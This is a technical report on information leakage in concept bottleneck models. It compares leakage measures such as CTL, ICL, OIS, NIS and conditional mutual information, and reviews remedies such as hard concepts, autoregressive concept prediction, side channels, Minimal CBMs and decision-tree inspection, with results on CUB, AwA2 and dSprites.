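To convert these percentages into bits, we need the entropy of a yes-or-no question whose likelier answer has probability p:

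h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

The label is evenly balanced, so its entropy is 1 bit. Knowing the true concept leaves h(0.75) = 0.811 bits of uncertainty, so the concept carries 0.189 bits about the label. Knowing the score leaves h(0.95) = 0.286 bits, so the score carries 0.714 bits. The CTL is therefore 0.714 − 0.189 = 0.525 bits. This means that more than half of the label's information reaches the label predictor through the "black wings" score but is unrelated to wings.

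The ICL works the same way. In the earlier four-species example, it is 1 − 0 = 1 bit for the leaky wing score and the breast score.

Other measures compare predictive performance instead of bits. Debole and colleagues used one that ranks the concepts by how strongly their true values correlate with the label, starting with the weakest. It then averages how far the learned concepts outperform the true ones, ignoring cases where they do worse. Concepts nearly irrelevant to the label should be of little use for predicting it, so starting with them makes leakage easier to see. *Measuring and Addressing Information Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Schoen, Abeloos and Herbin, 2025) proposes a measure called Irrelevant Concept Contribution.

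### Testing whether one concept reveals another

Two older measures, which Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues call the Oracle Impurity Score (OIS) and the Niche Impurity Score (NIS), do not use the label. They test only whether learned concepts reveal too much about other concepts.

To calculate the OIS, they train a small network for every pair of concepts. Each network receives the learned score for concept i and tries to predict the true value of concept j. Its AUC on test data becomes one entry in a table with k rows and k columns, where k is the number of concepts. They fill in a second table in the same way, but start from the true values of concept i. If Π̂ is the first table and Π the second, then

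OIS = (2 / k) ‖Π̂ − Π‖,

where the double bars mean squaring every entry, adding up the squares and taking the square root. The factor 2/k keeps the score between 0 and 1. The second table is the "oracle" of the name. It allows for real relations between concepts, so a model isn't penalised because black wings and black tails tend to occur together.

The NIS measures information spread across several scores. For each concept, it removes every learned score whose correlation with that concept exceeds a threshold. A network then predicts the concept from the remaining scores. The NIS is the network's average AUC over all concepts and all thresholds from 0 to 1. A value near 0.5 means the remaining scores contain nothing useful for predicting the concepts.

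The researchers tested both measures on the hand-built scores described earlier, in which each concept's score also encodes the other four concepts. For comparison, they made a pure version with random scores from the same ranges. The OIS was 4.7% for the pure scores and 22.6% for the impure ones, while the NIS was 66.3% and 72.4%, respectively. Four measures from disentanglement research, which studies how to separate the factors that vary in a dataset, gave almost the same results for both versions.

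The OIS passed this test, but it greatly understated the leakage. The true concepts in this dataset predict one another with an AUC of about 0.58, while a perfect predictor could recover every concept from the impure scores with an AUC of 1. These figures give an expected OIS of about 75%. The measured value was 22.6%, which suggests that the small networks could decode only part of what the scores contained. Any measure that relies on a trained network has this weakness, since the network may miss information that the label predictor, or a better network, could use.

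In another experiment, the OIS and NIS detected a fault that ordinary testing would have missed. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues trained two identical CBMs on dSprites, a set of simple drawn shapes. For one model, they added a background colour that matched the class in 75% of the images. This model had higher task accuracy in validation. On images without the added colours, it predicted the concepts about as well as the other model but predicted the labels poorly, even though the concepts completely determine them. Both impurity scores were significantly higher for this model. Its concept scores had probably encoded the background colour, which indicated the class and therefore carried information about the other concepts.

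They also found that impure scores made corrections less useful. On dSprites, random corrections improved a CBM that passed on probabilities but significantly harmed one that passed on logits, although the two initially had similar accuracies. The logit model had considerably higher OIS and NIS values. Logits require the percentile workaround, which might have caused the harm, so they also compared two logit models that differed only in the size of their label predictors. The one with the smaller predictor got worse after corrections, and it again had the higher impurity scores.

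### Objections to the impurity scores

Neither the OIS nor the NIS uses the task label. In the biopsy example, metastasis wasn't among the model's concepts, so neither measure would check whether the tumour-grade score carried information about it. They could detect this leak only if metastasis were related to another concept in the set. Such measures are therefore least reliable when the concept set is incomplete, which is when training rewards leakage most.

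The OIS also rises for reasons other than leakage. It counts any difference between the two tables, in either direction, and it includes the entries for how well each score predicts its own concept. An encoder that can't detect leg colour will therefore have a higher OIS even if its leg-colour score contains no information.

The NIS has no oracle to compare against. The pure scores in the test above had an NIS of 66% without any leakage, because the concepts themselves were related. A value of 66% could therefore be harmless for one dataset and worrying for another. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues found that both measures ranked the methods in the same order whether the concepts were independent or strongly related, so it is still fairly safe to compare models on the same data.

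*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (2024) tests whether a concept score depends only on the part of the input where the concept appears, by altering the other parts. On a dataset of images with two objects, some models' scores depended heavily on the wrong regions, while others' did not. The OIS and NIS were low for all of the models and did not reveal this difference, because they compare scores with true concepts and ignore which features produced the scores.

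CTL and ICL don't measure this either. If every bird with a striped wing in the data also has a striped tail, an encoder can predict "striped wing" from the tail without its score containing any extra information, and the explanation would still mislead the user. The 2024 paper treats its tests as complementary to the impurity scores, which seems right because an encoder can pass either kind of test and fail the other.

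Both impurity scores remain in use. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026), for instance, still reports them.

### How well the scores predict the effect of corrections

Parisini and colleagues measured how closely CTL, ICL and OIS each correlated with the intervention score across trained models. The eight dataset settings included versions of dSprites and 3dshapes with independent and with strongly related concepts. CTL and ICL correlated more closely with the score overall, but OIS did slightly better than ICL in three settings: both versions of dSprites and the version of 3dshapes with strongly related concepts.

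All three measures did worst on HAM10K, a collection of skin-lesion images, where the correlation was 0.49 for CTL, 0.41 for ICL and −0.06 for OIS. OIS was therefore useless as a guide to interventions on this dataset, and CTL and ICL were only moderately informative. This is disappointing because people would most want to know whether they can trust a corrected model in medical tasks like this one.

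The intervention score is an imperfect sign of leakage, as the concept embedding model's 18-point gain showed, so its correlation with CTL is hard to interpret. A weak correlation might mean that CTL misses leakage, or that the leakage it detects makes little difference once somebody has corrected every concept. A strong correlation shows that CTL predicts how a model will respond to correction, but not that CTL detects all the leakage.

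The plain CBM in the robot benchmark had a CTL of 0.052 when its concepts came from an incomplete list, so its scores contained somewhat more information about the label than the true concepts did. But rounding those scores changed its accuracy by 0.0 points, so the label predictor didn't use any extra information in the decimals. CTL measures how much information the scores contain, but an explanation becomes unfaithful only if the model uses the extra information.

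### Information that no single score contains

CTL examines one concept at a time and ICL examines two, so both can miss information spread across several scores. Suppose an encoder slightly raises or lowers its score for "black wings" to record a coin flip, u, and does the same with "red breast" to record a second coin flip, v. Suppose also that the label is 1 when exactly one of the coins landed heads, and that the true concepts are unrelated to the label and to each other.

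Neither score alone gives any information about the label, because knowing one coin leaves the other as uncertain as before. The scores also give no information about each other, so CTL and ICL are both zero. Yet a label predictor that receives both scores can determine the label every time. Training is unlikely to produce such an exact code, especially with a linear label predictor, which couldn't decode it. Less extreme versions are possible whenever the label predictor combines scores nonlinearly.

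A score can also lose some of its own concept's information and gain an equal amount from elsewhere. CTL compares the two totals, so the loss and the gain cancel out.

Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, avoid both problems by treating all the concepts together. They use the measure from the example of the 6s and 9s, which is what the learned concepts add about the label once the true ones are known:

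I(Y; Ĉ | C) = H(Y | C) − H(Y | Ĉ, C).

In the coin example, the true concepts leave 1 bit of uncertainty and the scores remove all of it, so the measure is 1 bit. For the migratory birds, it is 0.811 − 0.286 = 0.525 bits, the same as the CTL. The two measures always agree when a model has a single concept and its score determines the true value.

Makonnen and colleagues estimate the two entropies by training two classifiers. One predicts the label from the true concepts, and the other predicts it from the true and learned concepts together. They estimate each entropy as the average negative log probability that the classifier gives to the right label, then subtract the second entropy from the first to get the leakage. An overconfident classifier would make the remaining uncertainty look larger than it is, so they rescale each classifier's outputs to make its confidence match how often it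 is right.

The researchers checked the measure on artificial data in which they controlled the leakage. Each example had 500 or 2,500 random features. The first b features determined the true concepts, the rest supplied the leakage, and the label depended on both groups. The researchers built the "learned" concepts by hand from both groups, without an encoder. As b increases, fewer features are left to leak, so the estimate should fall.

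The leakage estimate did fall in nearly all the configurations, which covered datasets of 500 to 10,000 examples, 50 or 200 concepts and two levels of noise. Its quality depended a good deal on the type of classifier. XGBoost, which builds a sequence of decision trees that correct one another's errors, gave the clearest and most stable trends. A neural network with one hidden layer gave reasonable estimates when there was little noise. Random forests, which average many separate trees, often gave estimates that hardly changed with the amount of leakage.

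Some estimates were negative, which is impossible for the true quantity because also knowing the learned concepts can't increase uncertainty about the label. But a classifier with more inputs can overfit and make worse predictions, making the difference negative. Makonnen and colleagues reasonably regard these cases as a sign that the estimator needs adjusting. The negative estimates also show that a small positive estimate could be an error of similar size.

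The validation tests only whether the estimate moves in the right direction, without comparing it with a known number of bits. The settings also always left more features for the leak than there were concepts, so the tests never included a case without leakage and can't show that the measure gives zero when there is none.

In a preliminary experiment, the researchers replaced the hand-built concepts with those of a jointly trained CBM, still using artificial data. As the earlier argument about the joint loss predicts, estimated leakage fell when they increased λ, the weight on concept learning. They also suggest dividing the measure by I(X; Y | C), the most information that could leak from the input. The resulting proportion would be easier to compare across datasets. For example, a leakage of 0.5 bits would score 1 if only 0.5 bits were available to leak, but 0.1 if 5 bits were.

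### When the label doesn't come from the concepts

All of these measures are based on the concept scores and assume that the label predictor depends on them. *Measuring What Matters* includes a model for which this assumption is false. The paper reports CTL and ICL for four architectures on the robot task, using one training run of each. The concept list was incomplete because it named only six of the ten kinds of foot the robots can have.

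| Model | CTL | ICL |
|---|---|---|
| Plain CBM | 0.0523 | 0.0124 |
| Concept embedding model | 0.0982 | 0.0240 |
| Probabilistic CBM | 0.1084 | 0.0414 |
| Energy-based CBM | 0.0017 | 0.0000 |

Anyone choosing a model from this table would pick the energy-based CBM. It encodes the image once and uses that encoding both to detect the concepts and to predict the label. Until a user intervenes, it predicts the label from the image without using the concept scores. Training therefore does not push extra information into those scores, so they are free of leakage.

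The measures are correct that this model has the least leakage of the four, because its scores contain almost no extra information. But its explanation is also the least faithful, because the concepts it lists had no effect on the label.

Interventions expose the problem because they make the energy-based model switch to predicting the label from its concepts. In the version with CLIP-labelled concepts, the model classified 83.8% of the robots correctly without interventions, but only 66.2% when the researchers corrected at most one concept per robot. Supplying the model's own rounded concept predictions, which changed no concept, lowered accuracy by 44.5 points on the affected robots.

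Saralajew and colleagues propose measuring this kind of failure with the bypass gap, which is the difference in accuracy between a model and a linear probe on its concept scores. If the model is much more accurate than the probe, it is probably using information that the scores don't contain. On CUB with majority-voted labels, the gap was 7.2 points for a concept embedding model and 3.6 for a plain joint CBM.

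The smaller gap, 3.6 points, is hard to interpret. A plain CBM has no other route from the photograph to the label, so its true gap should be zero. Saralajew and colleagues suggest that part of the gap may arise because the model's label predictor was trained together with the encoder, while the probe learned from finished scores. A gap of a few points might therefore not be evidence of another route.

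A gap of zero can be misleading too. Suppose an energy-based model has a complete list of concepts and detects them all correctly. A probe could then predict every label from the scores, so the gap would be zero, but the model's own predictions would still not depend on the concepts. To establish that a model uses its concepts, one has to change them and check whether the prediction changes accordingly.

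### Estimating information and finding true concepts

Mutual information is easy to calculate from a table with only four scores, like the one for migratory birds. Real scores can take any value, so researchers have to estimate the information from a limited number of examples. The simplest method sorts the scores into bins and counts them. Bins 0.05 wide would put all 16 slots of the hand-built scores into one bin, and the hidden concepts would disappear from the estimate. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues chose AUC for their measures partly because estimates of mutual information are so sensitive to choices such as bin width.

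Parisini and colleagues use the KSG estimator, named after Kraskov, Stögbauer and Grassberger, which estimates mutual information from the distances between neighbouring data points rather than from bins. Its bias depends on how many dimensions the data have, which complicates comparisons between architectures. A plain CBM represents each concept with one number, but the concept embedding model in the robot benchmark uses a vector of 16 numbers, so some of the difference between their leakage scores could come from the estimator.

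The bigger practical obstacle is that CTL, ICL, the impurity scores and Makonnen and colleagues' measure all need true concept labels. Post-hoc CBMs are popular largely because people can build them without such labels, so these measures are hardest to apply to the models that most need checking. *Measuring What Matters* surveyed 123 papers on concept-based models and listed the ten datasets those papers use most. Each dataset has at least one problem, such as annotation errors, missing values or concepts that people disagree about.

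Errors in the concept annotations can look like leakage. The concept in the earlier example matches a balanced label 75% of the time and carries 0.189 bits of information about it. If annotators randomly record the wrong value for one photograph in ten, the recorded concept matches the label only 70% of the time and carries 0.119 bits. An encoder that detected the real concept perfectly would leak nothing but still have a CTL of 0.070.

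On CUB, the result can depend almost entirely on which labels one accepts as true. Saralajew and colleagues found that the majority-voted labels match the annotations of individual photographs for only about 82% of photograph-concept pairs. Counting only the annotations that crowdworkers marked as definite raised agreement to just 84% or so, so their uncertainty can't be the main reason for the mismatch. Many disagreements involve features hidden from view or differences between male and female birds.

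The majority vote gives each species its own combination of the 112 concepts, so the "true" concepts determine the species and H(Y | C) is zero. Makonnen and colleagues' measure can't exceed H(Y | C), so with these labels its true value is zero for every model, including one whose scores encode the entire photograph. The labels for individual photographs leave a great deal of uncertainty about the species, which the scores can reduce, so the same model could appear to leak heavily when measured with those labels.

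Comparing soft scores with rounded ones does not require the true concepts, but on CUB it has a similar problem. Saralajew and colleagues trained probes on both versions of a plain joint CBM's scores. When the model had learned from the labels for individual photographs, rounding lowered the probe's accuracy from 57.2% to 52.1%. When it had learned from majority-voted labels, accuracy fell only from 69.0% to 68.5%. The second model's decimals seem to add almost no information, but they have little to add because its rounded scores already identify most of the species.

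## Ways to reduce leakage and what they cost in accuracy

The most direct remedy is to use hard concepts, which removes any extra information carried by the decimals in the concept predictions. Independent training also keeps the label predictor from learning to exploit the encoder's regular mistakes. Researchers usually combine the two. In this report, "hard CBM" means a model that uses both.

How much accuracy a model loses when leakage is reduced depends on how much information about the label the concepts leave out. In *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Ragkousis and Parbhoo kept only 45 of CUB's 112 concepts and trained several CBMs with the same kind of label predictor, a network that produces logical rules. The hard CBM predicted the right species for 56% of photographs, a sequential soft CBM for 65% and a joint one for 72%. An ordinary network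 reached 84%. All three CBMs predicted the concepts with between 94% and 95% accuracy.

They also used handwritten digits, with concepts that describe only properties such as thickness, length and slant, each as small, medium or large. The hard CBM identified 46% of the digits. A joint CBM identified 98% when λ, the weight on concept learning, was 0.1. Raising λ to 100 increased its concept accuracy from 83% to 91%, but it then identified only 56% of the digits. Raising λ is the simplest way to reduce leakage in a joint model, but here it removed most of the accuracy that leakage had added.

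Hard CBMs still have some of the problems described earlier. A long list of yes-or-no answers can identify an image, concept labels can encode the class (as with "bird pizza"), and an encoder can predict a wing pattern from the bird's head.

### Predicting the concepts one after another

Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, tried to make hard CBMs as accurate as soft ones. They attributed the gap to an insufficient concept set and to the standard encoder, which predicts each concept separately and so can't represent that some combinations of concepts never occur.

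Suppose an encoder can't tell whether a beak is hooked or straight, and gives each concept a probability of 0.5. If the model draws a 0 or 1 for each concept separately, a quarter of the draws will have both kinds of beak and another quarter will have neither. A label predictor trained on true concepts has had no training examples of either combination. A soft label predictor, which takes the probabilities as input, can learn that 0.5 for both concepts means the beak is one or the other.

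Havasi and colleagues' autoregressive predictor uses the photograph and the values already drawn for earlier concepts to predict the next one:

p(c | x) = p(c₁ | x) × p(c₂ | x, c₁) × … × p(c_K | x, c₁, …, c_{K−1}).

Once the model has sampled a 1 for "hooked beak", the probability it gives "straight beak" can drop to nearly 0. The model draws 200 complete sets of concepts in this way and averages their label predictions. When a user corrects a concept, the model fixes its value in every set and gives more weight to the sets in which that value was likely. Correcting a later concept can therefore change the model's estimates of earlier ones.

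These were their results on CUB with all 112 concepts. The measure in the concept column is much stricter than usual because a photograph counts as correct only if every concept is right.

| Model | All concepts right | Species right |
|---|---|---|
| Soft, sequential | 46.1% | 73.9% |
| Soft, joint, λ = 0.1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| Soft, joint, λ = 0.01 | 0.1% | 82.1% |
| Hard | 68.0% | 79.5% |
| Hard, autoregressive | 81.4% | 81.7% |

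The autoregressive model came within one percentage point of the best joint model's accuracy. Corrections improved its accuracy but made the sequential and joint models less accurate. However, the hard models used a two-layer label predictor and the soft ones used a linear one, which may explain some of the difference. The autoregressive model also took about five times as long to train as the soft ones.

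The two figures in its row are almost identical, probably because CUB's majority vote makes learning which concepts occur together close to learning the list of species. A second task, predicting a hospital early-warning score from patients' vital signs, avoids this problem. The autoregressive model predicted the right score 48.5% of the time, compared with 48.0% for the best joint models.

### A separate channel for what the concepts miss

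When a concept set is incomplete, better concept prediction can't supply the missing information. Havasi and colleagues therefore added a side channel of unnamed yes-or-no concepts (100 on CUB) that the model learns without labels. When they trained on only some of the named concepts, the hard model with this channel was about as accurate as a soft joint model. When they switched the channel off by replacing its contents with values predicted from the named concepts alone, accuracy fell to that of a hard model without a channel.

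They used the channel to estimate how complete a concept set is:

completeness = I(C; Y) / I(C, X; Y).

Completeness is the share of the available information about the label that the concepts contain. In the example with four species, "black wings" provides 1 of the 2 bits, so completeness is 0.5. When completeness is low, a developer should look for more concepts. Debot and Marra point out that high completeness doesn't show that the model uses the concepts.

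A plain side channel can duplicate the named concepts. *Benchmarking and Enhancing Disentanglement in Concept-Residual Models* (Zabounidis, Oguntola et al., 2023) compares three ways to limit this. The first whitens the concepts and the channel together, which removes correlations. The second penalises correlation between the two, and the third penalises an estimated upper bound on their mutual information.

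The experiment tested which part each model relied on by replacing its concepts with the true ones, then with those of a randomly chosen image, and finally by randomly replacing the channel's contents. For CIFAR-100, the concepts are 20 broad groups of five classes each, so knowing the correct group narrows the answer to five classes. These are some of the resulting accuracies.

| Dataset | Restriction | No change | True concepts | Another image's concepts | Random channel |
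|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | None | 79% | 93% | 75% | 4% |
| CUB | Whitening | 79% | 96% | 60% | 22% |
| CUB | Mutual information | 76% | 96% | 19% | 44% |
| CIFAR-100 | None | 60% | 72% | 59% | 2% |
| CIFAR-100 | Whitening | 60% | 68% | 59% | 2% |
| CIFAR-100 | Mutual information | 60% | 83% | 8% | 11% |

When given another bird's concepts, the unrestricted CUB model still named the right species three times in four, so the concepts it displays have little to do with its answers. Testing it only with true concepts would not reveal this, since its accuracy then rises to 93%. Whitening did not fix the problem, most likely because a channel can be uncorrelated with the concepts and still encode them. The mutual-information penalty worked far better, and it lowered accuracy by three points on CUB and not at all on CIFAR-100. With CUB's original labels for each photograph, however, even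 the model trained with the penalty was right 54% of the time when given another bird's concepts.

Even a channel that contains nothing about the named concepts could still determine most predictions, which would leave the explanation incomplete. Debot and Marra therefore penalise reliance on the channel by adding a training loss for any difference between the model's normal prediction and its prediction with the channel switched off.

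On a task of adding two digits, models with flexible label predictors could then stay accurate without the channel. Models with linear predictors couldn't be both accurate and independent of the channel. In a linear model of celebrity photographs, the penalty lowered accuracy only from 84.94% to 84.75% and shifted weight from unnamed units to concepts such as "gray hair". *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) reports similarly selective use of the channel on pictures of clothing, where the channel varied mainly for classes that the concepts can't separate, such as shirts and T-shirts.

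Debot and Marra's measure assumes that the concepts themselves don't leak. If the scores are soft, penalising the channel may cause training to move the information it carries into the scores, where their measure wouldn't detect it. The penalty is therefore safest with hard concepts.

A side channel can also undermine corrections by keeping old information after a user has changed a concept. Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, address this by making the channel respond. Their model treats the logits of the concepts and the channel as one joint normal distribution, with covariances that it learns. For one concept and one channel unit, a correction that changes the concept's logit by Δ changes the unit's expected value by

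(covariance of the two / variance of the concept) × Δ.

With a variance of 1 and a covariance of 0.5, raising the concept's logit by 3 raises the channel unit by 1.5. This adjustment was not always enough. With 500 channel units, correcting concepts barely changed accuracy unless training had also penalised wrong labels after all the concepts had been corrected. With that penalty, the model responded strongly to corrections, but the channel still carries information that a user can't read.

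### Requiring a score to contain only its concept

Almudévar and colleagues try to remove the extra information from the scores themselves. Their Minimal CBM must predict each score from its concept, as well as the concept from its score. If knowing that a bird has black wings is enough to predict its wing score, the score contains no other information.

Formally, they penalise I(Z_j; X | C_j), the information that score Z_j contains about the photograph X once the true concept C_j is known. It equals the average over photographs of

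D_KL( p(z_j | x) ‖ p(z_j | c_j) ),

where D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. Here p(z_j | x) describes the scores the encoder may give this photograph, and p(z_j | c_j) describes the scores of all photographs with the same concept value. If the two always match, the score reveals nothing about the photograph except the concept.

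The second distribution is unknown, so Almudévar and colleagues replace it with a simple one, q(z_j | c_j). Any mismatch between q and the true distribution can only increase the average, so the result is an upper bound on the leakage, and training can lower the bound.

They make both distributions normal. The encoder outputs a centre, f_j(x), and adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1. For a yes-or-no concept, q has the same spread and is centred on a target t_j, which is 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent. The divergence between two normal distributions with the same standard deviation σ is the squared distance between their centres divided by 2σ², so the penalty is just a squared error:

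½ (f_j(x) − t_j)².

The full training loss is L_y + βL_c + γL_z, where L_z sums these squared errors over the concepts and γ sets how strongly training penalizes them.

Suppose the encoder gives crows a wing score of 4 and scarlet tanagers a score of 2. Both scores correctly indicate black wings, but a label predictor can use the difference to tell the birds apart. The new penalty is ½ for each bird and falls to zero only when both scores are 3. The noise also helps by masking small differences, such as 3.00 against 3.01. It hardly obscures the concept, since a score centred on 3 falls below zero only about once in 740 draws.

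To test the method, Almudévar and colleagues withheld some facts that help determine the label and measured how much the scores revealed about those facts beyond what the true concepts did. The table gives this extra information as a share of the total uncertainty about the withheld facts. MPI3D and Shapes3D contain controlled images of objects, and AwA2 contains photographs of 50 kinds of animal.

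| Dataset | Leakage: CBM | Leakage: Minimal, low γ | Leakage: Minimal, high γ | Accuracy: CBM | Accuracy: Minimal, low γ | Accuracy: Minimal, high γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D | 28.1% | 10.7% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 92.7% | 24.9% |
| Shapes3D | 18.1% | 2.5% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 30.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 18.5% | 18.0% | 17.6% | 73.8% | 72.4% | 70.5% |
| CUB | 3.8% | 3.4% | 2.4% | 77.6% | 78.3% | 73.5% |
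| AwA2 | 1.4% | 1.0% | 0.7% | 91.1% | 90.6% | 88.7% |

On the first two datasets, a strict penalty removed all the measured leakage and most of the label accuracy. Label accuracy should fall if the concepts don't determine the label. Hard models that predict from rounded concepts scored about the same, 24.2% and 29.7%. Concept accuracy stayed at 100% on these two datasets and fell by at most half a percentage point on the others.

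The low-γ result on Shapes3D shows a weakness in the measure. The task is to name an object's shape, and the withheld facts are the colours of the floor and walls. The model was right every time, though the concepts alone support only about 30% accuracy, so its scores must have contained a lot of extra information about shape. A test for floor and wall colour can miss that information.

Standard CBMs also kept information that was useless for the task. On Shapes3D, their scores removed 20.6% of the uncertainty about the object's orientation. The Minimal CBM's scores removed 0.0% at every γ, as expected when no task loss counteracts the penalty.

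The penalty was much less effective on natural images, especially CIFAR-10. Almudévar and colleagues suggest that this depends on the capacity of the backbone. The squared error may explain why. If the encoder gives a concept probability p of being present, the output that minimises the expected penalty is 3p − 3(1 − p), or 6p − 3. That is 2.4 when p is 0.9 and 0.6 when p is 0.6. An uncertain encoder therefore still produces graded scores, which can reveal other things about the image, just as distance from a decision boundary does.

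In hard models, rounding removes extra information from the label predictor's input but doesn't change the encoder's scores. On MPI3D, the scores inside an autoregressive model leaked 28.2%, the same as in a standard CBM. Almudévar and colleagues count this against hard models. It matters if someone reads or reuses the soft scores, but a user who sees only the rounded concepts sees exactly what the label predictor used.

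*Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* also limits the information passed from the input to the concepts, and it reports less leakage and higher accuracy. This is a counterexample to the usual trade-off, but the paper measures leakage with the two impurity scores, OIS and NIS, which are least reliable when concepts are missing.

### Where to set a corrected score

Almudévar and colleagues also object to Koh and colleagues' workaround for correcting logits, which sets a corrected concept's score to the 5th or 95th percentile of its training scores. This assumes that the concept alone determines the score. In a leaky model, the score also encodes other information, so changing the score changes that information too.

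The percentiles are also a poor guide to what a typical score looks like. By Bayes' rule,

p(z_j | c_j) = p(c_j | z_j) p(z_j) / p(c_j),

so the likely scores for a present concept depend on p(z_j), how common each score is. Scores often form two clusters, one for "absent" and one for "present", and a fixed percentile needn't fall near the middle of either.

The problem is worst for rare concepts. If 2% of the training photographs show a concept and the encoder ranks them correctly, the 95th percentile of all scores belongs to a photograph without it. A user who tries to correct the concept to present would then give the label predictor a score that means absent. In the usual version of CUB, the rarest attributes apply to ten of the 200 species, or about 5% of photographs, so the 95th percentile falls right at the border between photographs with the attribute and those without it.

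A Minimal CBM sets corrected scores to 3 or −3, the values that training already pushes scores toward. On CIFAR-10 and CUB, Minimal CBMs with a low or medium γ gained the most from corrections, especially when only some concepts were corrected, while standard CBMs sometimes got worse. On AwA2, where there was little leakage, all the models responded almost identically. Despite the objection, Marcou and colleagues still use the 5th and 95th percentiles.

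### Finding the leak with decision trees

Ragkousis and Parbhoo allow some leakage but confine it to places where a user can see it. They first train a decision tree to predict the label from the true concepts. Each of its end points, or leaves, holds a group of examples that the tree can't usefully divide further. They then try to extend each leaf using the soft scores of the concepts on the path to it. The extended tree must keep the same minimum number of examples per leaf, so any new split has to come from the fractional values of the scores.

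The information gained by a split estimates the leakage in bits. Suppose a leaf holds 100 birds, 50 from each of two species, and splitting them on a soft score gives two groups of 50, each 80% one species. Uncertainty about the species falls from 1 bit to h(0.8) = 0.72 bits, so the estimated leakage is 0.28 bits.

In one example from CUB, the available concepts could not separate red-bellied from red-headed woodpeckers. The extended tree separated them using the probability of a solid breast pattern, treating values below 70% as a sign of the red-bellied species. A user can accept this rule, which makes some sense, or stop at the original leaf and remain uncertain between the two species.

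With only the digits 6, 8 and 9 and three measurements as concepts, the original tree had 15 leaves. Scores from a separately trained encoder extended three of them. In the leaf with the largest leak, 0.230 bits, accuracy rose from 45% to 58%. Scores from a joint model extended six leaves and raised accuracy in that same leaf to 81%, with a leak of 0.968 bits.

Confining the leak lowers accuracy. On CUB with 45 concepts, a hard tree classified 46.5% of photographs correctly, a tree extended with the separately trained scores 47.4%, and a tree that could use soft scores from its first split 55.6%. The method can also miss leaks, because it tests only the concepts on each path and considers only splits that leave enough examples on both sides. Its main advantage is that developers can use it to see which groups of examples need another concept.

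### Gender in concept scores

*Mitigating Bias in Concept Bottleneck Models for Fair and Interpretable Image Classification* (Tong, Salaun and colleagues, 2026) tested whether reducing leakage also reduces gender bias. The models recognised 200 activities, such as frying, in 20,792 photographs of people. A concept layer ought to reduce this bias, since most of the concepts are objects and places unrelated to gender.

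Bias amplification is how much better one can guess a person's gender from the model's predicted activities than from the true activities, after adding enough random errors to the true activities to match the model's performance. The first row of the table shows results for a classifier that used CLIP's image embeddings directly. Adversarial training trains a second network to guess gender from the model's output, and trains the model to make gender harder to guess.

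| Model | Accuracy | Bias amplification | Accuracy after adversarial training | Bias amplification after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No concepts | 44.10% | 8.68% | 42.83% | 7.21% |
| CBM with few non-zero weights | 41.51% | 8.19% | 40.06% | 6.87% |
| CBM with top-k filter | 43.35% | 7.84% | 42.69% | 6.29% |

An ordinary sparse CBM was barely less biased than the model without concepts. Tong and colleagues suspected that information leaked through the many small contributions to each prediction. The prediction for one photograph of frying had 332 contributions, and the 307 smallest added up to about as much as the eight largest. When only the 25 largest were kept, the prediction changed to "cooking".

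The top-k filter keeps the k highest concept scores for each image and sets the rest to zero. Like NCC, it works image by image, while NEC counts weights for each class. It gave higher accuracy and less bias than the sparse CBM, so a better-designed restriction can sometimes improve both. There was still a trade-off in choosing k, since a larger k increased both accuracy and bias. The filter can't stop leakage completely, because the remaining scores keep their decimals and the selection of concepts also carries information.

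Deleting suspicious concepts did little to reduce bias. Tong and colleagues trained the CBM to predict gender and found that it relied on "a necktie" and "a blouse", but also on "clay" and "a mat". When they removed the most biased concepts and retrained the model, bias did not improve. They think the model had learned to infer gender from the remaining concepts. Setting the scores of the deleted concepts to zero without retraining reduced bias amplification by at most half a point and lowered accuracy by about 0.6 points.

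The best combination, a top-k filter with adversarial training, had 28% less bias amplification than the model without concepts and was 1.4 points less accurate. Much of that improvement came from the adversarial training, which also helped the model without concepts. Bias amplification is only an indirect sign of leakage, because a correctly detected necktie is evidence about gender even when its score contains no hidden information.

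### What a ranking by accuracy rewards

Marcou and colleagues compared leaky and hard models on the same photographs, using full and reduced lists of concepts. All the models had linear label predictors.

| Model | CUB, 112 concepts | CUB, 22 concepts | AwA2, 85 concepts | AwA2, 9 concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear predictor given the true concepts | 100% | 84.9% | 100% | 76.2% |
| Hard CBM | 69.6% | 47.9% | 92.3% | 68.2% |
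| Concept embedding model | 70.5% | 64.8% | 92.6% | 91.9% |
| Marcou and colleagues' model | 71.8% | 68.2% | 92.8% | 91.8% |

A hard CBM loses at most about two points of accuracy with full concept lists, but almost 24 with nine concepts on AwA2. With those nine concepts, the two most accurate models score more than 15 points higher than a linear predictor given the true concepts. They may gain a little from combinations of concepts that a linear predictor can't use, but most of the difference probably comes from information that the concepts don't contain.

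On CUB with 22 concepts, however, the hard CBM's accuracy is 37 points below what the true concepts allow. Concept detection errors therefore cause much of its shortfall, and a better encoder could recover some of that accuracy without leakage. The concept embedding model is also below that limit, but it could still be leaking, because leaked information can make up for the same errors.

When the concept list is incomplete, removing leakage usually lowers accuracy, so ranking models by accuracy alone favours the leakier ones. On the nine-concept version of AwA2, such a ranking would put the hard CBM last, although it is the only one of the three whose label predictor receives nothing except the named concepts.

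## Whether some leakage is harmless

The hard CBM with nine AwA2 concepts lost so much accuracy because those concepts leave out much of what distinguishes the animals. If a label depends on information that no concept covers, the label predictor can use that information only if it leaks. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that the concepts are similarly incomplete in most real tasks, so developers should control leakage instead of trying to eliminate it. Espinosa Zarlenga also cites user studies in which people valued accuracy over interpretability, and concludes that a useful CBM usually has to leak.

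Critics say that leakage makes corrections unreliable, makes models less interpretable, and makes them less safe, for instance by helping them learn misleading shortcuts. In *Position*, the slides that accompany the paper, Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) questions only the first two claims. The paper accepts the safety concern as legitimate but treats shortcuts as a problem of neural networks in general.

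### Sufficiency and localization

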